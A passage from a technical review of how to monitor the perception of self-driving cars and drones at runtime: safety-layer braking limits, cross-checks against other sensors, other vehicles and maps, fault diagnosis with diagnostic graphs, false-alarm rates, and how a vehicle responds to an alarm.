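v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

The simulation used an obstacle height of 0.75 m for the back of a car, braking at 7.5 m/s², a reaction time of 0.01 s and a margin of 0.1 m. These values give a limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), which corresponds to a D of about 21 m, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 m. On a wet road that allows braking at only 2.5 m/s², the limit would fall to about 10 m/s.

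The reaction time is optimistic. The researchers measured delays of up to 38 milliseconds for obstacle detection and 10 milliseconds for the rest of the safety layer, not counting time spent waiting for data. The limit is 17.4 m/s with this 48-millisecond delay, and 16.7 m/s if the car also has to wait 0.1 s for the next lidar scan.

Whenever either layer updates its list, the software checks whether the mission layer's objects sufficiently cover each obstacle from the safety layer. If an obstacle isn't covered, the software computes whether the car could collide with it before the car can stop. If so, the override brakes the car. A ghost object in the mission layer's list never triggers the override, because the software doesn't check the mission layer's objects against the safety layer's obstacles.

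The safety layer also returns control as soon as the mission layer detects the obstacle. If a deer jumps into the road and the mission layer misses it, the safety layer brakes. Once the mission layer detects the deer, the safety layer stops intervening, even if the mission layer's planned path hits the deer. Bansal and colleagues defend this by arguing that swerving or braking could cause a worse collision, a risk the safety layer cannot assess. The guarantee therefore covers missed objects but not bad decisions about detected ones.

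### Tests of Perception Simplex

The researchers first tested the lidar algorithm on 16 randomly chosen scenes from Waymo's dataset, all in clear weather.

| Obstacles | Count |
|---|---|
| Labelled in the 16 scenes | 98,224 |
| Far enough away for the lidar to measure the road in front of them | 93,030 |
| Of these, at risk of collision with the car | 7,565 |
| Detected according to the automatic comparison | 7,402 |
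| Apparently missed | 163 |
| Missed after manual inspection | 0 |

The researchers attributed 153 of the 163 apparent misses to labels that were too large or misplaced. In the other ten, the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes. By this count it missed nothing, which is impressive, but the same objects appear in many successive frames, so the 16 scenes provide far less independent evidence than 7,565 separate cases would. The people who judged the doubtful cases had also designed the system. The test also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal for a monitor that brakes automatically.

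In the second test, a car in a driving simulator approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s, starting from 10 to 100 m away, while the researchers removed that vehicle from the mission layer's output. For comparison, they ran every case with the brakes fully on from the start. The test had 2,400 runs, including normal driving.

At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the safety layer did as well as immediate braking. Some collisions were unavoidable even at these speeds. At 15 m/s the car needs 15 m to stop, so no system could have prevented a collision with a vehicle that was 10 m away at the start. Above 17.71 m/s, the safety layer had more collisions than immediate braking, as the analysis predicted. In another test, without errors, the system braked slightly more than Apollo alone when it passed a vehicle in the next lane.

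The guarantee applies to obstacles that stand still or move away from the car. The pedestrian from the first section is tall enough for the lidar algorithm to detect, but she is walking towards the car's path, so the car isn't guaranteed to stop in time. If the mission layer relies on the same lidar, a fault in that sensor can cause errors in both layers.

### Letting the safety layer use network outputs

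Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a parked car that the planned route would pass safely. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this unnecessary braking by letting the two layers exchange information.

The safety layer can report an obstacle that the planner missed and request a new plan. The car follows the new plan only if the safety layer can verify that the plan is safe. Otherwise, the car brakes. The safety guarantee still holds because every plan has to pass the same test.

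The other direction is riskier, since the safety layer now uses outputs that nobody can verify. The researchers draw a graph with an arrow from each function to those that depend on it, and distinguish three cases:

- **Independent functions:** if no chain of arrows connects a function with the obstacle detector in either direction, the safety layer may use its output. Their example is lane detection.
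- **Functions before the detector:** the safety layer may not use these, because one fault could then mislead both it and the detector.
- **Functions after the detector:** the researchers exclude these too, because using them would create a loop that their proof doesn't cover.

With lane information, the safety layer brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator without braking for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores those further away. The original guarantee still holds if obstacle detection is the only function that fails.

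If lane detection fails as well, the new design is riskier than the old one. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error alone leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the same for an undetected obstacle, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When both functions fail, the probabilities of an unsafe action are:

| System | Probability | With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
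| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 40% |
| Neural networks alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 60% |

Bansal and colleagues accept this because neither design guarantees safety when both functions fail. But double failures may not be rare. The paper's definition of independence rules out a path between the two functions but allows both to depend on the same source. In the experiments, a single network, TransFuser++, computed lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Low sun could make it both misplace a lane marking and miss a stationary car. The original safety layer would brake for that car, but the new one might place the car in the adjacent lane and only release the accelerator.

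The researchers tested the use of lane information in the CARLA simulator, running each system ten times in each scenario. They recorded the network's driving commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle present, so the commands were not adjusted for it.

| System | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle near own lane: collisions | Obstacle near own lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
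| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The improvement from one completed route to seven is probably real, but seven out of ten is compatible with a true completion rate from about 35% to 93%. The completed runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the network alone. There was no other traffic, the obstacles didn't move, and the researchers assumed that lane detection worked correctly.

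They tested the link to the planner separately in the nuPlan simulator, because TransFuser++ cannot accept such instructions. With an undetected obstacle in its own lane, the car completed the route in 29 of 39 runs (74%). It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the zone where the safety layer brakes. No test combined both links in one driving system.

### Whether more types of sensor help

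Tesla treats disagreement between sensors as a reason to use fewer types. It began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argued at the time that cameras are much more precise than radar, so combining them has little point when they disagree. In August 2025 he repeated that uncertainty about which sensor to trust makes driving less safe, and said Tesla had switched off radars in existing cars for this reason.

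Whether he is right depends on how the software responds to a conflict. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 100, independently of each other, and each reports one ghost per 100 km. A car that brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian misses one in 10,000 but brakes for two ghosts per 100 km. A car that brakes only when both agree hardly ever brakes for a ghost but misses two pedestrians in 100, which is worse than using the camera alone. So an extra sensor can indeed reduce safety if the rule is bad. But the software could also slow down gently when only one sensor reports a pedestrian. A car with only cameras still misses one pedestrian in 100, and no other sensor is there to reveal the miss. (If the sensors tend to miss the same pedestrians, the benefit shrinks.)

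The opposite view is that cars with several sensor systems work better and are safer, because each system can check the others. University of Michigan researchers argue this in The Conversation's *Autonomous vehicles can be fooled to see nonexistent obstacles*. The view rests on the sensors' different strengths. Cameras provide detail, lidar measures shape and distance accurately, and radar works in bad weather. The researchers had tricked a lidar-based system into reporting an obstacle that did not exist, and they stress that no sensor is immune to attack.

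In practice, extra sensors help only if the software can still use one when another fails. The three crashes that Bansal and colleagues list besides Tempe involved Teslas from the years when the company still used radar, so having two types of sensor did not prevent them. Driver assistance systems often disregard radar echoes from stationary objects, because bridges and road signs produce so many of them. The fusion networks that failed without lidar also support this limited claim. Software that can cope with a failed sensor was slow to develop. According to Duke University's *WARNING*, a report on attacks against camera-lidar fusion, there was no validated software in 2022 for judging whether lidar and stereo cameras agree, or for deciding what to do if they don't.

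### Comparison with roadside sensors and other vehicles

A car can also compare its object list with those of roadside sensors and other cars, which are in different positions and often use different detectors. Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, in *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* (2024), propose combining all these lists into a common model of the scene and testing each car's list against it. A car that misses a pedestrian whom several others report could then hand over control to a fallback system. Running the monitor at the roadside would keep it independent of the car's computer, but the messages take time to arrive and contain only part of the data available to the car's own software.

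*Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, 2026) describes three checks. An object that a car reports must lie where that car can see it. Connected cars that are in view of each other must report each other. Two cars must agree on which places are occupied where their views overlap. If two or more cars contradict the same car, its data becomes more suspect.

Their method also fuses the reports by dividing the scene into cells and computing the probability that each is occupied. This can hide a conflict, just as averaging positions does. Suppose every car classifies occupied and free cells correctly 90% of the time, and each cell starts at 50%. If one car reports a cell as occupied and another reports it as free, the probability returns to 50%, the same as for a cell that no car has seen. If three cars report an object and a fourth misses it, the probability is 98.8%.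 The map is almost certainly right, but you can't tell from it that the fourth car has a problem.

Antonopoulos and colleagues evaluated the fusion but did not measure how many errors the checks catch. In a roundabout, the visible share of the area rose from 24% with one connected vehicle to 86% with six. Recall for occupied cells rose from 0.82 to 0.94, while precision fell from 0.94 to 0.87.

These figures are based on exact vehicle positions. With random position errors of 2 m, recall for six vehicles fell to 0.81 and precision to 0.70. Position errors would also cause false alarms in the checks, because a car whose estimated position is 2 m too far to the left reports every pedestrian 2 m too far to the left.

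## Checks against maps

Sensors on the same car can all fail at once. If low sun blinds every camera, none will detect the traffic light at the next junction. A map made on another day still shows the light, so an object list without one is suspect. But the comparison works only if the map is current, the vehicle's estimated position is accurate and the scene is ordinary.

### What a map can predict

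Street maps such as OpenStreetMap show roads and buildings but often lack details such as exact road widths. High-definition (HD) maps for self-driving cars add lane boundaries and crosswalks, and some include signs, traffic lights and speed limits.

A map can reveal missed objects, as long as they are permanent. If the map shows a traffic light ahead and the network detects none, either the network has missed the light, something is hiding it, or the map is wrong. A missed pedestrian causes no such conflict, because maps don't show where people are.

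HD maps also give each lane's normal direction of travel, which helps detect reversed headings. If a reported car moves with the traffic but its box points the other way, the heading is probably wrong. If the car both points and moves against the traffic, it may really be driving the wrong way.

### From a position to a score

To predict where a mapped object should appear, software needs the car's position and its heading θ, measured anticlockwise from the map's x axis. If the object is Δx and Δy away from the car in map coordinates, then:

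distance ahead = Δx · cos θ + Δy · sin θ

distance to the left = Δy · cos θ − Δx · sin θ

pixels left of the image centre = focal length · distance to the left / distance ahead

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a traffic light 50 m ahead and 3 m to the right should appear 60 pixels to the right of the image centre. A housing 0.3 m wide covers only 6 pixels at that distance, and a heading error of 0.7° shifts the prediction by 12 pixels. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) located cars by matching camera detections to a map, and one heading error in ten exceeded 0.71°. The software therefore has to search an area around the predicted position, and it is more likely to accept a different light if that area is larger.

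For the road surface, the score can be a share of overlapping area. In *Street-Map Based Validation of Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, von Rueden, Wirtz and colleagues (2021) checked a network that assigns a class, such as road or pavement, to every pixel of a camera image. Their method works as follows:

1. It retrieves the roads around the car's position from OpenStreetMap.
2. It rotates and crops the map to the area the camera can see.
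3. It converts the network's output to a view from above and lays it over the map.
4. It computes two scores, leaving out mapped road that vehicles, people or plants may be hiding:

IoS = overlap / road area that the network reports

IoM = overlap / visible road area on the map

A low IoS means the network reported road where the map has none, as in one scene where it classified a parking area as road and the IoS was 88%. A low IoM means the network missed mapped road. In another scene, it missed a side street, and the IoM was 90%. Both scores are usually around 95%, so even a missing street lowers the IoM only slightly.

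### A concept for drones

A second sensor adds weight and uses power, which shortens a drone's flight. In *A Concept for Increasing Trustworthiness in Deep Learning Perception for UAS*, Schmidt, Rüter and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose using map data instead. They describe one check for static objects and another for moving ones. Both checks pass their scores to a planner that adjusts the route to the risk on the ground.

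The static check compares the class the network assigns to each pixel in the drone's image with the map. Satellite positioning can be off by up to 5 m, so the software first slides the network's output over a slightly larger piece of the map and keeps the position with the best match. A pixel scores 0 if its class differs from the map's. If the classes agree, it gets a weight that falls from 1 in the middle of an object to 0 near its edge, because networks make more mistakes at edges. A correct pixel at the edge of a building can therefore score as low as one that clearly contradicts the map. The Dempster-Shafer method described earlier avoids this by representing contradicting evidence separately from a lack of evidence.

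For moving objects, the concept replaces the detector's confidence with a score based on the surroundings. It uses an ontology, which here is a set of likelihoods that one kind of object occurs near another. Software calculates the likelihoods for fixed objects from the map, and engineers add those for people and vehicles by hand. In the paper's example, a person on a roof gets 10% and a person on the pavement 80%. The score is an average:

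plausibility = sum of the likelihoods for nearby map objects / number of these likelihoods above zero

If the software counts everything within 3 m, a person on a roof next to a pavement scores (0.1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.45. If an engineer sets the roof's likelihood to 0, the roof drops out of the average and the score rises to 0.8, so a person in an impossible place scores higher than one in an unlikely place. Schmidt and colleagues present the formula as one option among many and call the hand-set values somewhat arbitrary. They report no measurements and leave numerical tests of both checks to future work.

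Schmidt and colleagues also want the drone to detect changes since the map was made, such as a river that has spread after heavy rain. But if the network correctly identifies the new water, that water scores 0 because it contradicts the map.

### When the map is out of date

*Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) introduced the first public dataset of real changes to HD maps. It contains 1,043 recordings from six US cities, averaging 54 seconds each, and over 200 of them show a changed lane or crosswalk. Lambert and Hays also divided the cities into 30 × 30 m squares and counted changes over five months. About 7 squares per 1,000 changed in Pittsburgh, compared with 0.7 per 1,000 in Palo Alto. Overall, the chance that a car was meeting a changed square at any given time was about 1 in 18,000, or one for every 540 km of city driving.

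Lambert and Hays built a network that compares a camera image with a drawing of the map from the same viewpoint and decides whether the two still match. Real changes are rare, so they trained it on artificial ones, for example by deleting a crosswalk from the map. They averaged its accuracy on changed and unchanged scenes, so guessing would score 50%. One version scored 84% on artificial changes but only 72% on real ones, where the best version scored 73%.

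The 72% version recognised 67% of the changed scenes and wrongly reported a change in 22% of the unchanged ones. If only one square in 18,000 has changed, about one alarm in 6,000 would be correct. Lambert and Hays concluded that such a model was far from accurate enough for use in a car.

Newer results are not clearly better. Du and colleagues tested their system on real crosswalk changes from the same dataset. It recognised 49% of the changed cases and 66% of the unchanged ones. Its average was 57%, compared with 54% for the 2021 method. The 2021 method scored far higher in its original study, so the two tests are not comparable.

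Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) edited maps by hand in *ArgoTweak* to make the training changes more realistic. Models trained on scripted changes were 36 percentage points less accurate on real changes than on scripted ones. With hand-made changes, the gap was only 3.5 points. Even so, their models reached only 67% to 72% when deciding whether anything in a scene had changed, and about 61% for deleted elements.

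Lambert and Hays mostly left out temporary changes such as roadworks, although these are far more frequent in cities. They argued that object detectors should handle them by recognising cones and barriers. At roadworks, the software would then rely on the perception network to detect that the map is out of date, even though the map is supposed to be a check on that network.

### When the vehicle is wrong about its position

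A position error can make a correct output contradict a correct map. In the study by von Rueden and colleagues, the average overlap score between the hand-labelled road and the mapped road was only 0.50 out of 1 using the original GPS positions, and 0.88 using corrected positions. But the correction chose the position where the hand-labelled road best fitted the map, which a moving car cannot do because it has no such labels. The researchers then analysed only the better-fitting half of the scenes. Their results therefore apply to accurate positions and accurate maps, and the check would do worse with ordinary GPS.

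Where lanes are 3.5 m wide, a sideways position error of 3.5 m can place the car in the oncoming lane on the map. Every car ahead of it then seems to be driving the wrong way. Software can recognise the cause, as it can with a calibration error, because all objects are affected at once.

A vehicle can also find its position by matching what it detects to a map. Schmidt, Rüter and colleagues studied this for drones in *Vision-based Self-Localization for UAVs using Semantic Features and OpenStreetMap* (2025), because jamming and space weather can make satellite positioning unreliable. But using the same match to check the network's output is circular. Suppose the network places every road 3 m too far east. The matching step moves the drone's estimated position 3 m west to compensate, and the check passes. The static check in the DLR concept has the same weakness for any shift within its search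 area.

An outdated map also makes the position estimate less accurate, so map errors and position errors are not independent. When Du and colleagues let their system match against outdated map elements, its average sideways error rose slightly, from 12.5 to 16.3 cm.

### When the event is real but unusual

A pedestrian reported on a motorway conflicts with what a map implies about where people walk. Suppose that 99 out of 100 pedestrians reported on city streets are real, and that on motorways real pedestrians are a thousand times rarer but false detections are equally common. The odds that a report is real are 99 to 1 on city streets but only about 0.1 to 1 on motorways, so a motorway report is probably false, with a 9% chance of being real.

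Deleting the detection would still be a mistake. If hitting a person is 100 times as bad as braking for nothing, braking is worthwhile when the probability p satisfies 100p > 1 − p, or above about 1%, so the car should react at 9%. A realistic ratio is probably much higher than 100, which lowers the threshold. People in places where a map makes pedestrians seem implausible are also often in particular danger, because other drivers don't expect them either. The woman killed in Tempe was crossing away from any crosswalk, so a plausibility score based on crosswalks would have been lower for her.

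Doubting a reported free road is easier to justify. If the map shows a concrete barrier where the network reports free road, the barrier is probably still there. If the car follows the map and the barrier is gone, it loses a little time by slowing down or taking another route, whereas it crashes if it follows the network and the barrier is there.

A barrier on the map is evidence of an obstacle. An empty stretch of road on the map means only that the surveyors recorded no permanent object there, so it is not evidence that the road is clear now. A map can therefore justify adding a possible obstacle to the scene, but it rarely justifies removing one.

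An impossible position may not be enough reason to delete a detection. If the network reports a pedestrian 1 m inside a solid wall, the detection may be false, or it may be a real pedestrian on the pavement in front of the wall, with a distance error of 2 m. Deleting the detection would be reasonable only with further evidence, such as a clear lidar view of the empty pavement.

The DLR concept doesn't delete objects itself, but its scores could lead a planner to ignore them. If a planner ignored everything scored below 0.35, the default cut-off of Autoware's lidar detector, it would ignore a person on a roof whose score was 0.1, even though that person is the most important one to avoid when a drone is about to land there.

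### When the network already uses the map

Many networks that predict the road layout now also take an older map or a satellite image as input, which can improve their output considerably. In one experiment by Wild and colleagues, adding an older map raised average precision from 39 to 78. They also scored changed and unchanged elements separately, counting an element only if the model also gave it the right change status. On this harder task, their models reached 77 to 81 on unchanged elements but only 10 to 20 on changed ones. Much of the improvement therefore comes from preserving what the older map already contained. Peng et al. (2025), in *Uni-PrevPredMap*, likewise warn that such methods may perform substantially worse when the map is inaccurate or incomplete.

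Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ReSMap*, tested how much networks depend on their cameras by blanking all six camera images. The networks had to predict lane dividers, road edges and crosswalks in nuScenes scenes:

| Network | Input besides cameras | Average precision, normal images | Average precision, blank images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTracker | none | 40.3 | 0.1 |
| SDTagNet | street map | 25.8 | 4.0 |
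| SatforHDMap | satellite image | 27.0 | 14.3 |
| ReSMap, single frames | satellite image | 47.3 | 40.1 |

ReSMap keeps 85% of its score without camera input. Kim and colleagues designed it to keep working if the cameras fail, but this also makes agreement between its output and the satellite image weak evidence that the cameras recorded the same road. If a city has removed a lane since the image was taken, the network may still report the lane, and a check against the same image would pass. A disagreement would be more informative, because it would mean the network's output had departed from one of its own inputs.

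A better check would compare the map with an output that doesn't depend on it. ReSMap already computes separate predictions from the cameras and from the satellite image before merging them, so software could compare these two. But without the satellite image, the camera prediction would probably contain more errors in distant or hidden areas and cause more alarms there.

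## Combining checks: finding the faulty component and choosing a response

If a car's lidar detector reports a pedestrian and its camera detector doesn't, comparing their outputs doesn't show which is wrong. If the radar also reports somebody there, the camera detector is probably wrong. Software can extend this reasoning to many checks at once if engineers have recorded which errors can make each check fail.

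### Working out which component is wrong

Take three components, the lidar, camera and radar detectors, and three tests that compare them in pairs. Assume for now that a test fails whenever at least one of its two components is wrong:

| Wrong component | Lidar–camera test | Lidar–radar test | Camera–radar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass |
| Lidar | fail | fail | pass |
| Camera | fail | pass | fail |
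| Radar | pass | fail | fail |
| Two or three | fail | fail | fail |

The pedestrian example matches only the "camera" row. If all three tests fail, at least two components are wrong, but the results don't show which ones.

Real tests are less reliable, because two components that make the same mistake agree. When the only question is whether a pedestrian exists, two wrong answers are always identical. The pattern in the "camera" row could therefore also mean that the lidar and the radar have both reported a ghost and the camera is right. If each component is independently wrong in 1% of frames, a camera error is 99 times as likely as this double error. If roadside posts cause the lidar and the radar to report the same ghost once in 500 frames, a camera error is only about five times as likely.

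Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, generalise this reasoning with a diagnostic graph. The graph has a node for each failure mode, meaning a specific way a component or its output can be wrong, such as a missed object in the camera's list. Each test also has a node, connected to the failure modes that can make it fail. Other nodes hold prior knowledge, for example that a detector must be faulty if its output is. Each round of tests produces a pattern of passes and fails, called a syndrome, and software looks for the failure modes that explain it.

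One way to identify the faulty components is to search for the smallest set of faults that accounts for all the failed tests. Another is to search for the most probable set with a factor graph, which combines the error rates of the components and the tests. Antonante and colleagues also trained graph neural networks to predict the faults directly from the pattern of test results.

### How many faults the tests can identify

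A diagnostic graph is k-diagnosable if the test results always identify the faults correctly when at most k failure modes are active. This requires that no two different sets of up to k faults produce the same pattern of test results. The three-component example is 1-diagnosable because each single fault produces its own pattern, but it is not 2-diagnosable because any two faults make all three tests fail.

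The value of k depends on how reliable the tests are. Antonante and colleagues compare three assumptions and apply them to Baidu's Apollo, the driving system in their experiment:

| Assumption | No fault | Some of the faults a test covers | All of the faults it covers | k, three components | k, Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | pass | fail | fail | 1 | 5 |
| Weak-OR | pass | fail | pass or fail | 1 | 3 |
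| Weaker-OR | pass | pass or fail | pass or fail | 0 | 0 |

Weak-OR allows for two components that make the same mistake. Weaker-OR also allows a test to miss a single fault. Every test may then pass despite a fault, just as in a fault-free system, so the software isn't guaranteed to identify even a single fault. It may still be right most of the time.

The theory comes from research since the 1960s on computers that test one another. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, illustrate it with five processors in a ring, each of which tests the next. Identifying up to k faulty processors requires at least 2k + 1 processors, each tested by at least k others. Five processors would be enough to identify two faulty ones, but each processor in the ring has only one tester, so only one can be identified. If processor 1 is faulty, processor 5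 detects this, but processor 1's test of processor 2 is then unreliable. No other processor tests processor 2, so a fault there could go unidentified.

Adding sensors without adding comparisons between them therefore doesn't help much. In the Apollo experiment, three tests cover each possible fault in an object list, which fits the limit of 3 under Weak-OR.

### The experiment with Apollo

Antonante and colleagues monitored four components of Apollo: the lidar, camera and radar detectors and the sensor fusion. Each produces a list of objects, which can be wrong in three ways: it misses an object or includes one that isn't there, it places an object more than 2.5 m off, or it gives an object the wrong class. Comparing the four lists in pairs for each kind of error gives 18 tests. Nine of these compare the fused list with one of its own inputs, so they provide less independent evidence than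 the nine that compare two detectors.

The test for missed and ghost objects compares the number of objects in two lists. If the camera misses a pedestrian and reports a ghost elsewhere, the count stays the same and the test passes, though the position test may fail. The researchers labelled the true faults with the same rule, so they didn't count such a frame as a missed object in the evaluation either.

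The system ran in ten simulated scenarios, including an overturned lorry and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked lorry, at different times of day and in different weather. Running the tests every 0.3 seconds gave 1,650 samples, of which 165 were held out for the final evaluation. Identification means deciding whether each failure mode is active, while detection means deciding only whether anything is wrong.

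| Method | Identification, all failure modes | Identification, object lists only | Detection, based on object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 88.5% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 96.5% | 89.1% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 93.7% | 89.1% |
| Blame the less reliable component | 92.4% | 94.7% | 89.1% |
| Blame both components | 84.9% | 89.1% | 89.1% |

The high identification figures are less impressive than they look, because most failure modes are inactive most of the time. For the object lists, the published percentages correspond to 146 active failure modes out of 1,980. A program that always output "no fault" would be correct in 92.6% of cases.

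Precision and recall are more informative. The factor graph had the best balance of the two among the methods, with a precision of 85% and a recall of 67%. It found 98 of the 146 active failure modes and reported 17 that were not active. It took 0.8 milliseconds per sample. Using two successive rounds of tests raised the highest precision among the methods from about 90% to 97% but hardly changed the factor graph's accuracy.

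The results may not carry over to new streets. The samples came from only ten scenarios and were only 0.3 seconds apart, so the test samples probably resembled the training samples. The search for the smallest set of faults relied on the Weaker-OR assumption, for which k is 0, so the guarantees for three or five faults didn't apply to it.

### Why simple rules detect faults just as well

The simple rules in the table raise an alarm as soon as one test fails. They were right in 147 of the 165 test samples, compared with 146 for the factor graph. When the researchers based the factor graph's detection on its results for components instead of object lists, it was right in only 107 samples.

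The factor graph can attribute a failed test to a false alarm. Return to the three-component example and suppose that only the lidar–camera test fails. Each component is wrong in 1% of frames, each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, and each test misses a fault 10% of the time. The possible explanations are:

- **No component is wrong, and the test gave a false alarm:** 0.99³ · 0.01 · 0.99² ≈ 0.0095
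- **The camera is wrong, and the camera–radar test missed it:** 0.01 · 0.99² · 0.9 · 0.99 · 0.1 ≈ 0.0009
- **The lidar is wrong, and the lidar–radar test missed it:** also about 0.0009

A false alarm is therefore the most likely explanation, with a probability of about 84%. A program that reports only the most likely explanation raises no alarm, whereas a simple rule does. Raising no alarm helps with identification, where identifying a healthy component as faulty counts as an error. But a 16% chance that a detector is wrong could well justify slowing down, so monitoring software should pass on the probabilities as well as the most likely explanation.

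If the pattern is ambiguous, the vehicle can sometimes collect better evidence. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that predicts the test results for each possible fault and chooses the movement that best separates the predictions. In its example, a space robot explores an asteroid with a camera. If the image contains few recognisable points, the lens may be damaged or the surface may be featureless. When the robot turns, a damaged patch stays in the same part of the image, while the surface moves out of view. The method penalises movements that take the robot far from its planned path and assumes that only one fault is present at a time.

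### How false alarms add up

Twenty checks that are each wrong once in 100,000 frames produce 7.2 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second, if their false alarms never coincide. A single speed limit tested on 20 objects gives the same total. If all 20 checks always raised false alarms together, for instance because they shared one faulty speed reading, they would cause about one interruption every three hours. If the error rate instead applies to each object separately and 20 objects are in view, the total with no overlap is 144 an hour.

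Suppose real errors that these checks can catch occur once every ten hours. At 7.2 false alarms an hour, only about one alarm in 73 would be correct. Reducing the combined rate to one false alarm per 1,000 hours would require each of the 20 checks to raise a false alarm in no more than one frame in 720 million. Showing that combined rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 hours of driving without a false alarm.

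Ignoring brief alarms considerably reduces the number of false alarms. In 30 minutes of ordinary simulated driving, a monitor described in *LSRE* (2025) wrongly classified 8.29% of frames as unsafe. Requiring the evidence to persist before the classification changed reduced this to 0.98%. At ten frames a second, that would still be about 350 frames an hour, though many may belong to the same alarm.

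### Choosing a response

How many false alarms a car can tolerate depends on how it responds to each one. Antonante and colleagues leave the choice of response to future work, although the first alarm in an additional simulated scene with a deer came seven seconds before the collision.

| Response | If the alarm is right | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | the error reaches the planner | no harm |
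| Lower the object's confidence | a ghost may disappear, but a missed object stays missing | a real object may disappear |
| Keep the worst case | the car allows for a missed or misplaced object | the car gives way to something that isn't there |
| Slow down gently | the software gains time and the car can stop sooner | a short delay |
| Stop | the car avoids a collision ahead if there is enough room | a car behind may hit it, or it may block the road |

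Ignoring an alarm is reasonable if the error makes no difference to the planned path. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) tests for this by constructing a plausible alternative scene when a monitor detects an error, then comparing the risk of the car's plan in the perceived and alternative scenes. Misplacing a parked car on a side street hardly changes the risk, while missing a pedestrian ahead changes it a great deal. In simulation, the method scored twice as high as the best alternative method on a measure that combines precision and recall.

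Lowering an object's confidence can have the same effect as deleting it if the score falls below the cut-off. Keeping the worst case is safer for objects ahead. If the lidar places a car at 20 m and the camera at 24 m, the planner uses 20 m, and if only one sensor reports a pedestrian, the pedestrian stays in the list. But a car that keeps every possible false detection may brake too often, and which case is worst can depend on whether another vehicle is close behind.

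Slowing down gently often gives the best balance. Suppose the car drives at 12 m/s and only one sensor reports a pedestrian 30 m ahead. If the car brakes at 1.5 m/s² for one second while the software collects ten more frames, it slows to 10.5 m/s and has 18.75 m left. It can then stop in 18.4 m by braking at a gentle 3 m/s². If it hadn't braked during that second, it would have 18 m left and need 24 m to stop at the same rate. If the alarm was false, the car speeds up again and loses about an eighth of a second. Seven such alarms an hour would delay the car by about one second in total, whereas seven emergency stops would be intolerable.

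Hard braking does prevent collisions when the danger is real. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Xiong, Liu and colleagues trained a monitor to predict collisions from a driving network's internal values and planned path. In simulated emergencies, braking to a standstill when the monitor raised an alarm cut the collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. In *Dual Stress* (2026), full braking from the moment of the alarm avoided 82 of 85 simulated collisions. But *Dual Stress* had not yet tested braking at times without an alarm, so some of the benefit may come from braking itself rather than from the timing of the alarm.

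Testing a monitor on scenes chosen for their danger also makes false alarms look rare. When Xiong and colleagues set their monitor to catch half of all collisions, 95% of its alarms were correct in simulated emergencies. On ordinary nuScenes recordings, 47% to 63% were correct, depending on the driving network.

### A ladder of responses and the trouble with stopping

Engineers can arrange responses so that a car stops only when milder measures have failed. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, extend the group's earlier camera-lidar monitor in this way:

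1. If one perception network disagrees with the majority, the system leaves its output out of the fusion.
2. If the scene contains something unlike the training data, the system switches to a simpler program without neural networks, which groups lidar points and classifies the groups by size and shape.
3. If neither measure is enough, the car makes an emergency stop. A remote operator can also take over.

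The majority can be wrong, so leaving out the outvoted network may remove the only correct report of a pedestrian. With only two networks, there is no majority when they disagree. In a test of such a setup, a real car approached a box with a picture of a car on it. The camera network classified the picture as a truck, the lidar network reported no vehicle, and the car stopped. Stopping was sensible because the box was in the road. The group hasn't yet validated the automatic switch to the simpler program.

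A car that stops because of uncertainty can create new dangers. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects publicly reported incidents. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin in 2026, a driverless car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle. The collection doesn't show how often stopping does harm, or whether a false alarm from a perception check caused any of these stops. But cars in one fleet usually share their software, so a badly chosen limit could stop many of them in the same conditions.

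Stopping in a good place also requires perception, which may be what has failed. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a "blind safe stop" for a car that has lost all outside information about its position. The car relies only on its wheel-speed and steering sensors. The override in Perception Simplex has a narrower task, braking only for obstacles that its lidar algorithm detects.

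### When acting on an alarm pays

A monitor can predict failures well and still do more harm than good. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this for simulated robot arms controlled by neural networks. They saved the state of the simulation at many points in 1,562 attempts at a task and restarted it from those points more than 128,000 times, either letting the robot continue or making it perform a fixed recovery movement. They used the recorded times to calculate the effect of a third response, stopping and starting again.

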